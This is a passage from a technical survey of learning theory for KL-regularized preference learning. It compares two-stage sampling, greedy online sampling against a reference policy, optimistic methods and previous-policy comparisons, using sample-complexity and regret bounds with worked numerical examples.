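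For a constant reward range and small ε, the lower bound from Zhao and colleagues matches n but has no term corresponding to m, although they describe their lower bounds as matching. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) accordingly lists the two-stage guarantee among those with no matching lower bound. Any guarantee for a learner that starts from π0 must include some dependence on coverage, as Kim and colleagues accept, but it is less clear whether that dependence has to be multiplied by η².

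### Why the proof works

Write Δ = R̂ − R⋆ for the error of the final reward estimate. The approximation (η/2)·Var(Δ) for the gap holds only when errors are small, and the proof needs a version for errors of any size. Let R_γ = R⋆ + γΔ, which moves from the true reward at γ = 0 to the estimate at γ = 1, and let π_γ be its Gibbs policy. The derivative of J(π⋆) − J(π_γ) with respect to γ is ηγ times the variance of Δ under π_γ, averaged over prompts. Integrating gives

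J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ γ Var_γ(Δ) dγ ≤ η E_γ[Δ²] for some γ between 0 and 1.

Zhao and colleagues derive the same inequality from the mean value theorem. In the running example, estimating the third reward as 0.8 instead of 1 gives (η/2)·Var(Δ) = 0.024 under π⋆ and 0.017 under π̂. The true gap, 0.020, lies between these two values.

Earlier analyses bounded the gap by the size of the reward error, averaged under π⋆ and π̂, and did not use the curvature of J. After n samples from π0, the typical error under π0 is of order 1/√n. The error under another policy is at most C times as large, so reducing the gap to ε takes on the order of C²/ε² samples, or 100 million when C = 100 and ε = 0.01.

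The squared bound averages the error under π_γ, which the learner cannot sample from because π_γ depends on the unknown R⋆. The first stage solves this by making π̂₀ close enough to π_γ that the learner can sample from π̂₀ instead.

A fit to m ratings from π0 has a mean squared error under π0 of order B² log(N)/m. By the definition of D², the squared error on any single response is at most D² times this average. If m is of order η²D²B² log N, with a large enough constant, the error is at most 1/η on every response that π0 can produce. Step 5 pools the two batches so that the final fit R̂ still includes the first-stage data and satisfies the same bound as R̂₀. With preference labels, the same bound holds after subtracting a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change a Gibbs policy.

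Now compare the two policies:

π_γ(a|x)/π̂₀(a|x) = exp(η[R_γ(x,a) − R̂₀(x,a)]) · Z(R̂₀)/Z(R_γ).

Both R_γ and R̂₀ are within 1/η of the true reward, so they differ by at most 2/η. The exponential and the ratio of the normalising constants are then each at most e², so the probability ratio is at most e⁴ ≈ 55, however skewed π0 is.

The second stage reduces the squared error under π̂₀ to order B² log(N)/n. Reweighting from π̂₀ to π_γ multiplies this by at most e⁴, so

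J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ η · e⁴ · E_π̂₀[Δ²], which is of order ηB² log(N)/n.

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives the required n. The coefficient D² does not appear because it matters only for reaching an accuracy of 1/η, which does not depend on ε. An estimate with errors of 1/η is good enough to sample from, but it may not be good enough to output, since its policy can have a gap of up to 1/(2η), or 0.1 in the running example.

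### Coverage as a sum and as a product

A learner that skips the second stage has to reach its final accuracy with reference data. The error on each response is then D² times the average error, right down to the target, and the requirement becomes ηD²/ε. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* notes that removing the second stage turns the algorithm into an offline method with this multiplicative dependence on D². For the running example, with η = 5, D² = 100 and constants and logarithms dropped, the two requirements are:

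| Target gap ε | First stage, η²D² | Second stage, η/ε | Two-stage total | Reference data only, ηD²/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 500,000 |

The saving is a factor of 17 in the first row and 67 in the second, and it approaches D² = 100 as ε shrinks. It disappears at a target gap of about 0.2, where the two totals are equal. The unchanged reference policy already has a gap of 0.194, so a target that rough would not be useful in this example.

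A better analysis could not remove the product for offline learners. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives the settled worst-case rate for K responses and data from π0 as

K·C(π⋆)/(ε · max(ε, 1/η)),

which is ηK·C(π⋆)/ε for small ε. The hard cases in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* resemble the one behind Kim and colleagues' offline lower bound, with many rare responses of which half are slightly better than the rest. An offline learner faces the same poor odds of drawing them for every sample, while an online learner can raise the odds after the first stage.

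The sample sizes in the table look small because they omit the constants, but 2,500 is a fair estimate for the first stage here. The third response is the hardest to learn about, since π0 produces it only about 25 times in 2,500 draws. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 25 ratings are enough to estimate its mean to within 1/η = 0.2 about 95% of the time. The proof requires far more. It needs m to be at least 128η²D²B² log(2N/δ), which is about ten million ratings for this three-response problem with δ = 0.05. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the required number of ratings scales, but not for choosing a sample size.

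The benefit disappears if the first stage is too short. With only 100 reference draws, there is a 37% chance that the third response never appears, in which case the data don't determine its reward. If the fit happens to set that reward to 0 and gets the other two rewards right, π̂₀ produces the third response with probability 0.5%, or about 2.5 times in 500 second-stage draws. π0 produces it twice as often, so the learner would have done better to keep sampling from π0.

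The two-stage schedule also limits regret when users see every response. As before, suppose that each reference draw adds about one unit of regret and that T is a million. With ε = 0.001, the first stage adds 2,500. The 5,000 second-stage draws add at most 0.1 each, or 500 in total, and the output policy adds at most about 1,000 over the remaining rounds. The total is about 4,000, compared with about 22,000 for the constant mixture in the previous section. Regret still grows like √T because the learner stops learning after the second stage. A smaller ε reduces the later regret but lengthens the second stage, and total regret is lowest when ε is of order 1/√T.

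### How large D² can be

The whole advantage depends on D² being moderate. If the reward of one response can vary independently of all others, D² is at least the reciprocal of that response's probability under π0. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, would then make D² at least about 10³⁰. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, which reduces D², but D² is hard to compute for a neural network.

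Zhao and colleagues cite two observations about language models to support the assumption of good coverage. Choosing the best of several samples from π0 can rival a policy carefully tuned by reinforcement learning in open-ended conversation, and π0 can solve most of the problems in some mathematics datasets given several attempts. Both observations show that π0 produces good responses reasonably often, which is evidence about probability ratios for the optimal policy. D² is more demanding because it concerns the reward error on every response that π0 can produce, including very bad ones.

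D² also has to account for differences between prompts. In the lower-bound construction above, π0 is uniform over two responses, so no probability ratio exceeds 2. But two candidate reward functions may disagree on only one of the M prompts, which makes the squared error there M times the average, so D² = M. With 1,000 prompts and η = 5, log N is about 693, and the first stage needs on the order of η²D² log N ≈ 17 million labels. Using reference data alone, the analysis based on the ratio C = 2 gives a gap of 0.01 after about ηC log(N)/ε ≈ 700,000 labels. The guarantee with additive coverage therefore requires about 25 times as many labels on this problem as the one with multiplicative coverage, because the first depends on D² and the second on C.

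Linear reward models avoid the extreme values but can still need many labels. With d features, D² is of order d at best and so is log N, so the number of labels in the first stage grows like η²d². At η = 5, a linear model with 4,096 features would need on the order of 400 million labels, ignoring constant factors.

An optimistic learner can avoid the dependence on coverage when there are few possible responses. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that an optimistic learner choosing among K responses has regret of order ηK log²T, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better than order ηK log T in the worst case. Neither bound depends on D² or C. With K = 3, η = 5 and the logarithms dropped, the learner needs about 1,500 rounds for a gap of 0.01 and 15,000 for 0.001, compared with 3,000 and 7,500 for the two-stage method, so the two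 methods are comparable on the running example. For a language model, K is the number of possible texts, so a bound proportional to K is too large to be useful.

### Local coverage

A learner under a KL penalty will never adopt some policies, such as one that always gives an extremely rare response. It therefore seems wasteful to require that π0 cover them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) introduced a local condition, which limits the probability ratio only for policies π whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most some ρ:

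C_ρ = sup π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all such policies, prompts and responses.

Zhao and colleagues use ρ = 2ηB. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out that the local coefficient can never exceed the global one. The two can be equal. In the running example, ρ is 10 and the policy that always gives the third response has a divergence of only ln(100) ≈ 4.6, so C_ρ and C are both 100.

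For long responses, the local condition excludes little. Suppose a response has probability e^(−150) under π0, and a policy gives it probability 0.05 and otherwise follows π0. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is about 7.3, inside the ball, but the probability ratio for that response is above 10⁶³. *The Importance of Online Data* acknowledges that errors can still grow exponentially when the KL divergence is bounded, and leaves open whether local coverage is necessary.

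Under this condition, Zhao and colleagues prove a sample requirement of order C_ρη/ε, omitting B and log N. By their calculation, the earlier analysis gives C_ρ²/ε², so the dependence on ε improves, but C_ρ still multiplies the bound. Their proof reweights directly from π0 to π_γ, and the second stage brings no advantage. The proof uses only Gibbs policies, whose ratio to π0 never exceeds e^(ηB), so e^(ηB) could replace C_ρ. This value is finite for every reference policy, but it is e¹⁰⁰ when η = 20 and rewards lie between 0 and 5.

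Zhao and colleagues left open whether an additive bound is possible under local coverage. The obstacle is the first stage, which has to bring the error below 1/η on every prompt. Probability ratios control errors only on average over prompts, and the average can be small even when there are a few prompts on which R̂₀ is badly wrong and π̂₀ is a poor sampler. This cannot happen with a single prompt, where D² is at most the largest value of 1/π0(a).

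The closest later result is Kim and colleagues' theorem on repeated on-policy batches. It also separates coverage from accuracy, but it does not settle the question for KL balls and general reward classes. Their half-and-half sampler with a designed distribution has a two-round guarantee that does not depend on coverage.

### Preference labels and the reward range

The factor e^B in the preference version comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Near a reward difference of B, the slope of σ is between e^(−B)/4 and e^(−B). A large error in the estimated reward difference therefore changes the predicted preference very little, so the labels provide little information about the error.

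The factor e^B is the odds that a labeller prefers the best response to the worst when their rewards differ by B. In the running example, B = 1 and the factor is 2.7, which raises the requirements at ε = 0.01 from 2,500 and 500 to about 6,800 and 1,360 if D² stays at 100. If labellers prefer a correct answer to a nonsensical one 99% of the time, B is at least 4.6 and the requirements for both stages grow by a factor of at least 99. Rescaling the rewards does not reduce the factor, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their scale.

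Zhao and colleagues regard the factor as common in RLHF theory. Kim and colleagues consider it relatively mild compared with coverage, which can be exponential in ηB rather than B. However, in the two-stage bound the factor also multiplies the second stage, where coverage no longer matters.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exponential factor is avoidable. The method divides learning into about R_max intervals, where R_max is the reward range. In each interval, the current policy generates the first response in each pair and a fixed sampler generates the second. The first sampler is π0, and the policy learned in each interval becomes the sampler for the next. A policy that beats a weak sampler almost every time must be better by at least a constant amount of reward, so each interval improves the sampler.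 Eventually the two responses are of similar quality, which puts their comparison on the steep part of the logistic curve, where labels are informative.

The algorithm also rewards policies that are likely to beat the sampler, which is a form of optimism about preferences. For preference models that are linear in d features, Chen and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of

d·R_max⁷ log|R|/ε²

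comparisons, up to logarithms, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The gap here is in ordinary reward, with the KL penalty vanishing as the sample grows, which explains the ε². The polynomial is an advantage only for very large reward ranges. R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) for every range between about 1.2 and 21.5, and a range of 21.5 corresponds to odds of about two billion to one. The result answers the question of whether exponential growth is inherent in preference learning, but for realistic odds the e^B factor is the smaller of the two.

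### Sampling from the fitted policy

Steps 3 and 6 assume a planning oracle, a procedure that produces exact samples from π0 exp(ηR̂)/Z for any reward function. Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating it by rejection sampling, among other methods. Rejection sampling draws responses from π0, accepting each with probability exp(η[R̂(x,a) − max R̂]), until one is accepted. The expected number of draws is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under π0, which is 42.6 for π⋆ in the running example.

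Coverage therefore still acts as a multiplier, but on the number of generated responses instead of labels. With ratings and ε = 0.01, the second stage needs 500 labels but about 21,300 draws from π0. Adding the first stage brings the total to 23,800 generated responses, compared with 50,000 for the learner that uses only reference data. The saving is seventeenfold in labels but only about twofold in generated responses. This tradeoff is good when people supply the labels, and much less attractive when a cheap automatic scorer does.

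The number of draws is at least the exponential of the KL divergence between the target and π0, because the largest probability ratio is at least the geometric mean of the ratios. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the same exponential growth in the number of draws for hard constraints, which either allow or forbid each response.

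A practical sampler has to stop after a fixed number of attempts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a version that returns its first draw if it has accepted nothing. With 100 attempts per response in the running example, this happens about 9% of the time, so the result is a mixture of the target policy and something close to π0. In the second stage this is nearly harmless, because the mixture still gives each response at least 91% of its intended probability. In the output policy it adds about 0.002 to the gap, which is acceptable for a target of 0.01 but not for 0.001. The sampler also needs an upper bound on the probability ratio to set its threshold. If the threshold is below the largest ratio, even the accepted responses follow the wrong distribution.

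For long responses, a sampler can instead work step by step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies a sampler that is guided by estimated values of partial responses and can backtrack. It bounds the sampler's KL-regularised regret when the errors in those estimates are bounded. The two-stage theorem has no term for these errors. It also does not cover the error from training a new model towards the Gibbs policy, which developers usually do.

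### Simulations

Zhao and colleagues test the method on synthetic data only. Prompts are random points on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and there are five possible responses. Each response has a hidden vector of norm 5, and its reward is the inner product of that vector with the prompt. The reference policy is uniform. They compare two-stage sampling with m = n against drawing the same total number of samples from π0, and repeat each trial ten times. With preference labels, the two-stage learner has a much smaller suboptimality gap. Changing η also markedly changes the number of samples needed, in line with the theory.

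These experiments confirm that the second stage is useful, but only in settings where coverage is easy. A uniform policy over five responses has a largest probability ratio of 5, and for ratings D² is 50, the number of responses times the dimension. The theory predicts the largest savings when good responses are rare under π0, which the simulations don't test. Rewards do vary widely, from −5 to 5, so e^B could be as high as e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The learner still improves with ordinary sample sizes, so the exponential factor in the bound is far too pessimistic, at least in this setting.

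## Comparing the fitted policy with the reference policy in every round

The two-stage method has to run its first stage long enough, and the learner cannot check when it has. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed an algorithm without stages, in which every pair contains one response from the fitted policy and one from π0.

### The algorithm

The fitted policy starts out equal to π0. In each round t, the learner

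1. receives a prompt and draws one response from the fitted policy π̂_t and one from π0;
2. asks a labeller which response is better;
3. refits the reward function to all labels so far by maximum likelihood;
4. adopts the Gibbs policy of the new estimate as π̂_{t+1}.

Earlier online methods with guarantees added a bonus to the fitted rewards, or drew the second response from a policy designed to produce uncertain comparisons. Both require the learner to compute how uncertain each response is, which takes a lot of computation outside simple reward classes.

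Labels reveal only differences in reward, so the learner needs a baseline. The reference response provides one that stays the same from round to round. In the running example, this baseline is usually the first response, which π0 produces 90% of the time. The table shows how often each pair occurs once the fitted policy has reached π⋆.

| Pair | Both from π0 | One from each | Both from π⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
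| Third and first | 1.8% | 38.6% | 22.1% |
| Second and first | 16.2% | 30.7% | 16.3% |
| Third and second | 0.2% | 4.2% | 26.9% |
| Same response twice | 81.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |

Using direct comparisons alone, the learner needs about 5,300 mixed pairs to estimate the difference between the third response and the first with a standard error of 0.05, compared with the earlier figures of 9,200 pairs from π⋆ and 113,000 from π0. Mixed pairs are less useful for telling good responses apart. They seldom contain both the second and third responses, so the learner mostly has to compare each with the first and subtract, which combines the errors of both estimates. Using all the labels, the learner needs about 8,600 mixed pairs to estimate the difference between the third response and the second with the same standard error, compared with 4,800 pairs from π⋆.

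### Why regret grows logarithmically

Wang and colleagues published a short proof in September 2026. It assumes Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1, and N candidate reward functions, including the true one, R⋆. Let Δ_t be the difference between the reward estimate in round t and R⋆.

The first step bounds the loss in a round by a squared error. As in the two-stage proof, the loss is at most η times the mean of Δ_t² under some Gibbs policy π′_t whose reward function lies between the true one and the estimate. Shifting all the rewards for a prompt by a constant leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged, so the proof can first subtract from Δ_t its average under π0. This gives

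J(π⋆) − J(π̂_t) ≤ η E[(Δ_t(x,a) − Δ_t(x,b))²], with a from π′_t and b from π0.

Here b has the same distribution as the second response in the learner's own pairs, and only a comes from a policy that the learner never sampled.

Next, the proof uses the fact that a maximum-likelihood estimate must fit the past labels well. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

Σ E_i[(Δ_t(x,a) − Δ_t(x,b))²] ≤ 24e² log(2NT³/δ),

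where the sum runs over the past rounds i < t and E_i averages over pairs like those in round i, with a from π̂_i and b from π0. The factor e² comes from converting errors in preference probabilities into errors in reward differences.

The third step connects π′_t to the policies that produced the data. Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of e^η of π0, so any two Gibbs policies are within a factor of e^(2η) of each other:

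π′_t(a|x) ≤ e^(2η) π̂_i(a|x) for every prompt, response and past round.

In the running example with η = 5, the largest possible ratio is about 8,800, which is below the bound e^(2η) of about 22,000. Wu and colleagues point out that classical bandits have no such bound. Without the penalty, the candidate optimal policies are usually deterministic, so the ratio between two of them can be infinite.

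It follows that the squared error under π′_t is at most e^(2η) times the squared error in each past round, and therefore at most e^(2η) times the average over all t − 1 of them. The second step limits that average to order log(NT/δ)/t. Finally, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T, summing over rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ η[4 + 24e^(2+2η)(1 + log T) log(2NT³/δ)],

which is of order η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ). Because T appears in both logarithms, the bound strictly grows like log²T.

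The bound in the original analysis by Wu and colleagues has the eluder dimension where the new bound has its first log T. For three responses with unrestricted rewards, the rating version of that dimension is about 3 log T, so the new proof gains little, but the gain can be substantial for rich reward classes. The new proof does not need to count surprises, because the data from every past round already cover every policy the learner could adopt.

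The constants in the bound are too large for it to be useful in planning. With η = 5, a hundred candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 40 billion rounds.

### What each half of the pair contributes

Drawing one response in each pair from π0 allows a smaller exponential factor than the published one. For any fixed first response, if the second comes from π0, the mean squared difference between their errors is at least the variance of Δ_t under π0. The past labels therefore keep this variance at order log(NT/δ)/t, even if the fitted policy has been producing the wrong responses. The variance under π′_t is at most e^η times the variance under π0, so e^η can replace e^(2η) in the regret bound. With η = 5, this reduces the factor from about 22,000 to 148. In the running example the factor is at most 100, because no policy can make a response more than 100 times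 as likely as π0 does.

This argument doesn't use the response drawn from the fitted policy. A learner that draws both responses from π0 in every round and refits after each label therefore also has logarithmic regret for its fitted policy. The offline theorem of Wu and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. It guarantees a gap of ε after on the order of ηe^(2η) log(N/δ)/ε pairs from π0, so the gap after t pairs is of order 1/t. So logarithmic regret alone isn't evidence that sampling from the fitted policy helps.

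The benefit is in the constant. A large-sample approximation for the running example, with unrestricted rewards and a fitted policy already close to π⋆, gives these expected losses:

| Sampler | Loss in round t | Regret added between rounds 10,000 and 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from π0 | 167/t | 770 |
| One from each | 13/t | 60 |
| Both from the fitted policy | 11/t | 52 |

Replacing one of two reference draws with a fitted draw reduces the loss about thirteenfold. Replacing the other as well reduces it by only a further 13% and removes the protection that reference draws provide when the fit is bad.

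These figures include only the fitted policy's regret. Over the same rounds, the reference responses in the mixed pairs add about 192,000 of regret at a constant rate, so regret that counted both responses would grow linearly in T.

With numerical ratings, the learner doesn't need a second response for comparison. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for a learner that draws a single response from the fitted policy in each round, and that bound covers every response shown. If the learner uses comparisons and draws both responses from the fitted policy, the ratio argument still gives regret of order ηe^(2η) log T for both responses, up to the other logarithm. But the improvement to e^η is no longer available, and Xie and colleagues give an example in which online DPO makes no progress for ½e^(η/8) rounds, which shows that this sampler can cause a delay exponential in η.

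### General preferences

The algorithm also works under the general preference model, where the learner fits the preference function P and aims for the equilibrium of a two-player game. The first player tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

E[P(x,a,b)] − (1/η) KL(π¹ ‖ π0) + (1/η) KL(π² ‖ π0), with a from π¹ and b from π².

At equilibrium both players use the same policy π_P, which satisfies

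π_P(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) exp(ηP(x,a,π_P)),

where P(x,a,π_P) is the probability that a beats a response drawn from π_P. Since π_P appears on both sides, there is no closed form, and Wu and colleagues compute it in their experiments by repeated substitution. The game has value 1/2 by symmetry. The loss in a round is 1/2 minus what the fitted policy achieves against its strongest opponent.

The equilibrium policy still has the form of π0 times the exponential of η times a number between 0 and 1, so the same ratio bounds apply. Wang and colleagues show that the loss in a round is at most 2ηe^η times the mean squared error of the fitted preferences, on pairs with one response from π̂_t and one from π0. The new factor e^η comes from the strongest opponent, which is a different policy from π̂_t. The proof has to measure the distance between these two policies relative to π0. Moving from π̂_t to earlier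 fitted policies costs e^(2η) as before, and the regret is of order

η·e^(3η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

The original proof by Wu and colleagues has a term η³e^(9η), which is about 4 × 10²¹ for η = 5. The new factor, ηe^(3η), is about 16 million at the same η.

A second version of the bound replaces e^(3η) log T with e^η times the eluder dimension. It avoids the factor e^(2η) because the pairs in the loss bound have the same distribution as the pairs the learner draws in that round. For η = 5 and a million rounds, the second version is smaller when the eluder dimension is below about 300,000.

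### Greedy sampling or optimism

Optimistic methods avoid the exponential factor entirely. For ratings, the method K-UCB adds to each fitted reward a bonus proportional to the uncertainty U of that response, capped at 1, and samples from the resulting Gibbs policy. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues keep the fitted policy for the first response but replace the reference draw with the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. With d for the eluder dimension, both methods have regret of order

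η·d·log(NT/δ).

For very large η, a second bound of order √(dT log(NT/δ)) is smaller. This bound does not depend on η and matches the usual rate for bandits without a penalty.

The proof for comparisons bounds the loss in a round by η/8 times the squared difference between the largest and smallest reward errors for a prompt. This bound contains no probabilities, so no probability ratio can enlarge it. But the learner has to control the error on every response, however rare, which is why it picks the most uncertain opponent. For a language model, finding that opponent would mean searching over all possible texts.

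Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the smaller Bradley–Terry bound when e^(2η) log T is below d. For a million rounds and an eluder dimension of 10,000, this requires η below about 3.3. Penalties used in practice are often much weaker. Li and Yan note that the best KL weights for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, were around 0.01 and 0.02. These correspond to η between 50 and 100, for which e^(2η) is at least 10⁴³. At such values the optimistic method has a far smaller bound, but comparing two upper bounds can't establish which method performs better.

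Wang and colleagues test the tradeoff in a small simulation that uses ratings instead of comparisons, with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They run greedy sampling and K-UCB for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling has much lower regret at small and moderate η. As η grows, its policy becomes more concentrated and may stay on a suboptimal response, and at large enough η, K-UCB has lower regret.

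The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but greedy sampling does better than its bound suggests. With nine combinations of prompt and response, the eluder dimension is at most about 62 when λ = 1, so greedy sampling has the better bound only when η is below about 1.

Wu and colleagues find a different ranking at η = 1, where greedy sampling ends with slightly higher regret than optimism. Their simulation uses comparisons among six responses, with five-dimensional prompts and responses. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, since they use coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5, well below what the proofs require. With the theoretical constants and unrestricted rewards, the K-UCB bonus in a problem of Wang and colleagues' size would stay at its cap until a response had about 220 ratings. A bonus that large wastes many rounds on poor responses, but a small one may help even under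 a strong penalty.

### A reference policy that nearly always loses

A fixed baseline is informative only if it sometimes wins. Li and Yan construct a problem in which it almost never does. There is one prompt with three responses:

| Response | True reward | Probability under π0 |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 1 − 2/κ |
| a₁ | r_max | 1/κ |
| a₂ | r_max − 2 | 1/κ |

This result assumes that η is at least 1 and that κ is between 4 and e^(ηr_max). The learner draws one response from its current policy and one from π0, and fits rewards with a VPO-style bonus that uses π0 as the calibration policy. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's suboptimality gap is at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round min(κ, ½e^(r_max)).

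With η = 5, r_max = 10 and κ = 1,000, the reference response is a₀ in 99.8% of rounds. Against a₀, the odds of winning are about 22,000 to 1 for a₁ and 3,000 to 1 for a₂. Both win practically every time, so the labels don't show which is better. The fit gives both the maximum reward, and the fitted policy splits its probability evenly between them, although the optimal policy gives nearly all of it to a₁. The gap is about 0.86. Over the first thousand rounds, the learner has about an 11% chance of getting no label that would correct the fit.

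This failure can occur without the bonus. Once a₁ and a₂ have each beaten a₀ and neither has lost, maximum likelihood alone assigns both the maximum reward.

Two kinds of event can end the deadlock. The reference policy may produce a₁ or a₂, which happens in a fraction 2/κ of rounds and can lead to a direct comparison between them, or a₀ may win a comparison, with a probability that shrinks like e^(−r_max). The failure lasts only while both events are unlikely, which requires both poor coverage and a wide reward range. This is why the proposition contains a minimum.

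The logarithmic bound is consistent with this example. The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so even the worst response beats the best about 27% of the time. At r_max = 1, the period of failure in the proposition would end before the second round. For a wider reward range, the ratio factor in the proof grows to e^(2ηr_max), and the factor for converting label errors into reward errors grows like e^(2r_max). Since κ is at most e^(ηr_max), the bound is easily large enough to allow for the whole period of failure. Using the reference half of the pair reduces the ratio factor to κ in this example, but the label factor remains. The remedy is an opponent about as good as the fitted policy, but a fixed π0 can't match the fitted policy once the learner has improved enough.

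### Is the KL penalty essential?

The proof relies on two effects of the KL penalty. The penalty makes the loss grow with the square of the reward error, and it keeps every policy from moving too far from π0. Other penalties can have similar effects.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace KL with a general f-divergence, the average under π0 of f(π/π0) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. Their results require the derivative f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. The optimal policy is then

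π⋆(a|x) = π0(a|x) h(η[R⋆(x,a) − λ(x)]), where h is the inverse of f′ and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Forward KL (which reverses the two policies in the divergence), Jensen–Shannon divergence, and KL combined with chi-squared all meet these conditions. Total variation does not, because its derivative takes only two values. Plain chi-squared also fails, because its derivative is finite at zero. A policy under that penalty can give a response zero probability, and a learner that samples from it would get no more data on that response.

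For penalties that qualify, the loss in a round is still at most a multiple of the squared reward error. An optimistic algorithm that compares the current policy with the previous one has regret of order

η·M·d·log(NT/δ), where M is the largest value of h′/h over the rewards and policies in question.

For ordinary KL, h is an exponential and M = 1. For forward KL, h′/h equals π/π0, so M is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. When η is above 1, no function of η alone bounds that ratio. If the rewards in the running example were 0, 0 and 1, the ratio would be about 80 at η = 5, and if the best response were rarer under the reference policy, the ratio would grow roughly in proportion to 1/π0. So the logarithmic rate carries over to forward KL, but its constant again depends on coverage.

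The paper's second algorithm uses the sensitivity of the optimal policy to changes in the reward instead of computing a bonus, and its suboptimality gap is of order 1/T. These results show that fast rates don't require a KL penalty. But neither algorithm is greedy sampling against π0, so we can't tell from them whether that method works under other penalties.

A February 2026 result by Lee and colleagues is closer to that question. It gives polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling with strongly convex regularisers, which are penalties that curve at least as sharply as a quadratic. The result applies to a model in which preferences depend on pairs of response features, and it assumes that the data cover these features. So greedy sampling can succeed without KL, but the learner needs some other source of coverage. Wang and colleagues consider the two sets of assumptions too different to compare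 the bounds directly.

### When only the top-ranked response matters

Kang proved in April 2026 that temperature-zero regret stays bounded under greedy online learning if the best response leads by a fixed margin in every candidate reward function. The class of reward functions must also be compact, so that a finite number of functions can approximate all of them. Under these conditions, the loss from choosing the top-ranked response is either zero or at least some fixed amount. Any reward function whose top-ranked response incurs a loss also predicts labels on pairs from π0 worse than the true function does, by at least a fixed amount γ₀ > 0. The fitted policy stays within a bounded factor of π0, so every online round provides some evidence against such a function. The probability that such a function still fits best after t rounds therefore falls exponentially, like e^(−ct), and the expected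 losses have a finite sum however long learning continues.

That total can be enormous. If B is the largest absolute reward after centring under π0, then c is proportional to e^(−8ηB)·γ₀². For η = 5 and B = 1, Kang's bound exceeds 10¹⁹ times the largest possible loss in a round. Drawing one of the two responses from π0 instead of the fitted policy would reduce the exponent from 8ηB to 4ηB. Kang's offline theorem, where both responses come from π0, has no exponential factor. As with the logarithmic bound, the analysis treats the difference between the fitted policy and π0 only as a disadvantage.

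The margin condition is very strong because it applies to every reward function in the class, not just the true one. Suppose that two reward functions rank different responses first, and the class contains a continuous path from one to the other. Somewhere along the path the two leading responses must tie, which violates the condition. A linear or neural reward model whose parameters can vary continuously therefore satisfies the condition only if all its reward functions agree on the best response to almost every prompt, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate functions.

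Kang's simulation suggests that a margin in the true reward alone may be enough in practice. It uses six responses, rewards with 25 parameters, and η equal to 1, 2 or 3. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class violates the condition, because it includes a reward function that is zero everywhere. Even so, the temperature-zero loss, averaged over 50 runs of 200 rounds, falls to nearly zero well before round 100. But Kang selected a favourable problem, generating random ones until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The 47th was the first to qualify, with a smallest lead of 0.27, so even a margin in the true reward was uncommon among the problems he generated.

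## Choosing a better second distribution than the reference policy

Comparisons with a fixed reference policy become less informative as the learner improves. The learner can instead draw its second response from an earlier version of its own policy, a distribution designed to make the reward estimate accurate, or a combination of several reference models.

### The previous policy

Li and Yan propose an algorithm that avoids both VPO's deadlock and uninformative comparisons with a weak reference policy. Let π_t be the policy in round t. In each round the learner

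1. draws one response from π_{t−1} and one from π_t, and asks a labeller which is better;
2. chooses the reward function R that maximises the log-likelihood of all labels so far plus α times a bonus, which is the best KL-regularised value attainable under R minus the expected reward of π_t under R;
3. adopts the Gibbs policy of R as π_{t+1}.

VPO subtracts the expected reward of a fixed calibration policy. Here the calibration policy is the current policy, so the bonus is largest for reward functions under which the learner could improve most on its current behaviour.

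The bonus has a simple form. The best attainable value is (1/η) log Z_R, and R = (1/η)[log(π_R/π0) + log Z_R], so the normalising constants cancel:

bonus = −(1/η) E[log(π_R(a)/π0(a))], with a from π_t.

In their monograph on reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues use this identity to combine steps 2 and 3 into a single DPO-style loss on the policy. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the current policy tends to produce. The learner needs only a stored copy of the previous policy and some unlabelled samples from the current one, and doesn't have to compute how uncertain each response is.

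In VPO's deadlock, the policy splits nearly all its probability between the bad responses a₁ and a₂, and the best response, a₀, never appears. Suppose a learner with the recentred bonus starts from that state, with η = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1. Raising the rewards of a₁ and a₂ also raises the value of the current policy, which the bonus subtracts. The bonus is about 0.78 if a₀ has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. It is about −0.08 if those rewards are reversed, which is the fit that keeps VPO in the deadlock. The learner therefore favours the first fit, so its next policy produces a₀ about 99% of the time, and the next pair almost certainly compares a₀ with a₁ or a₂.

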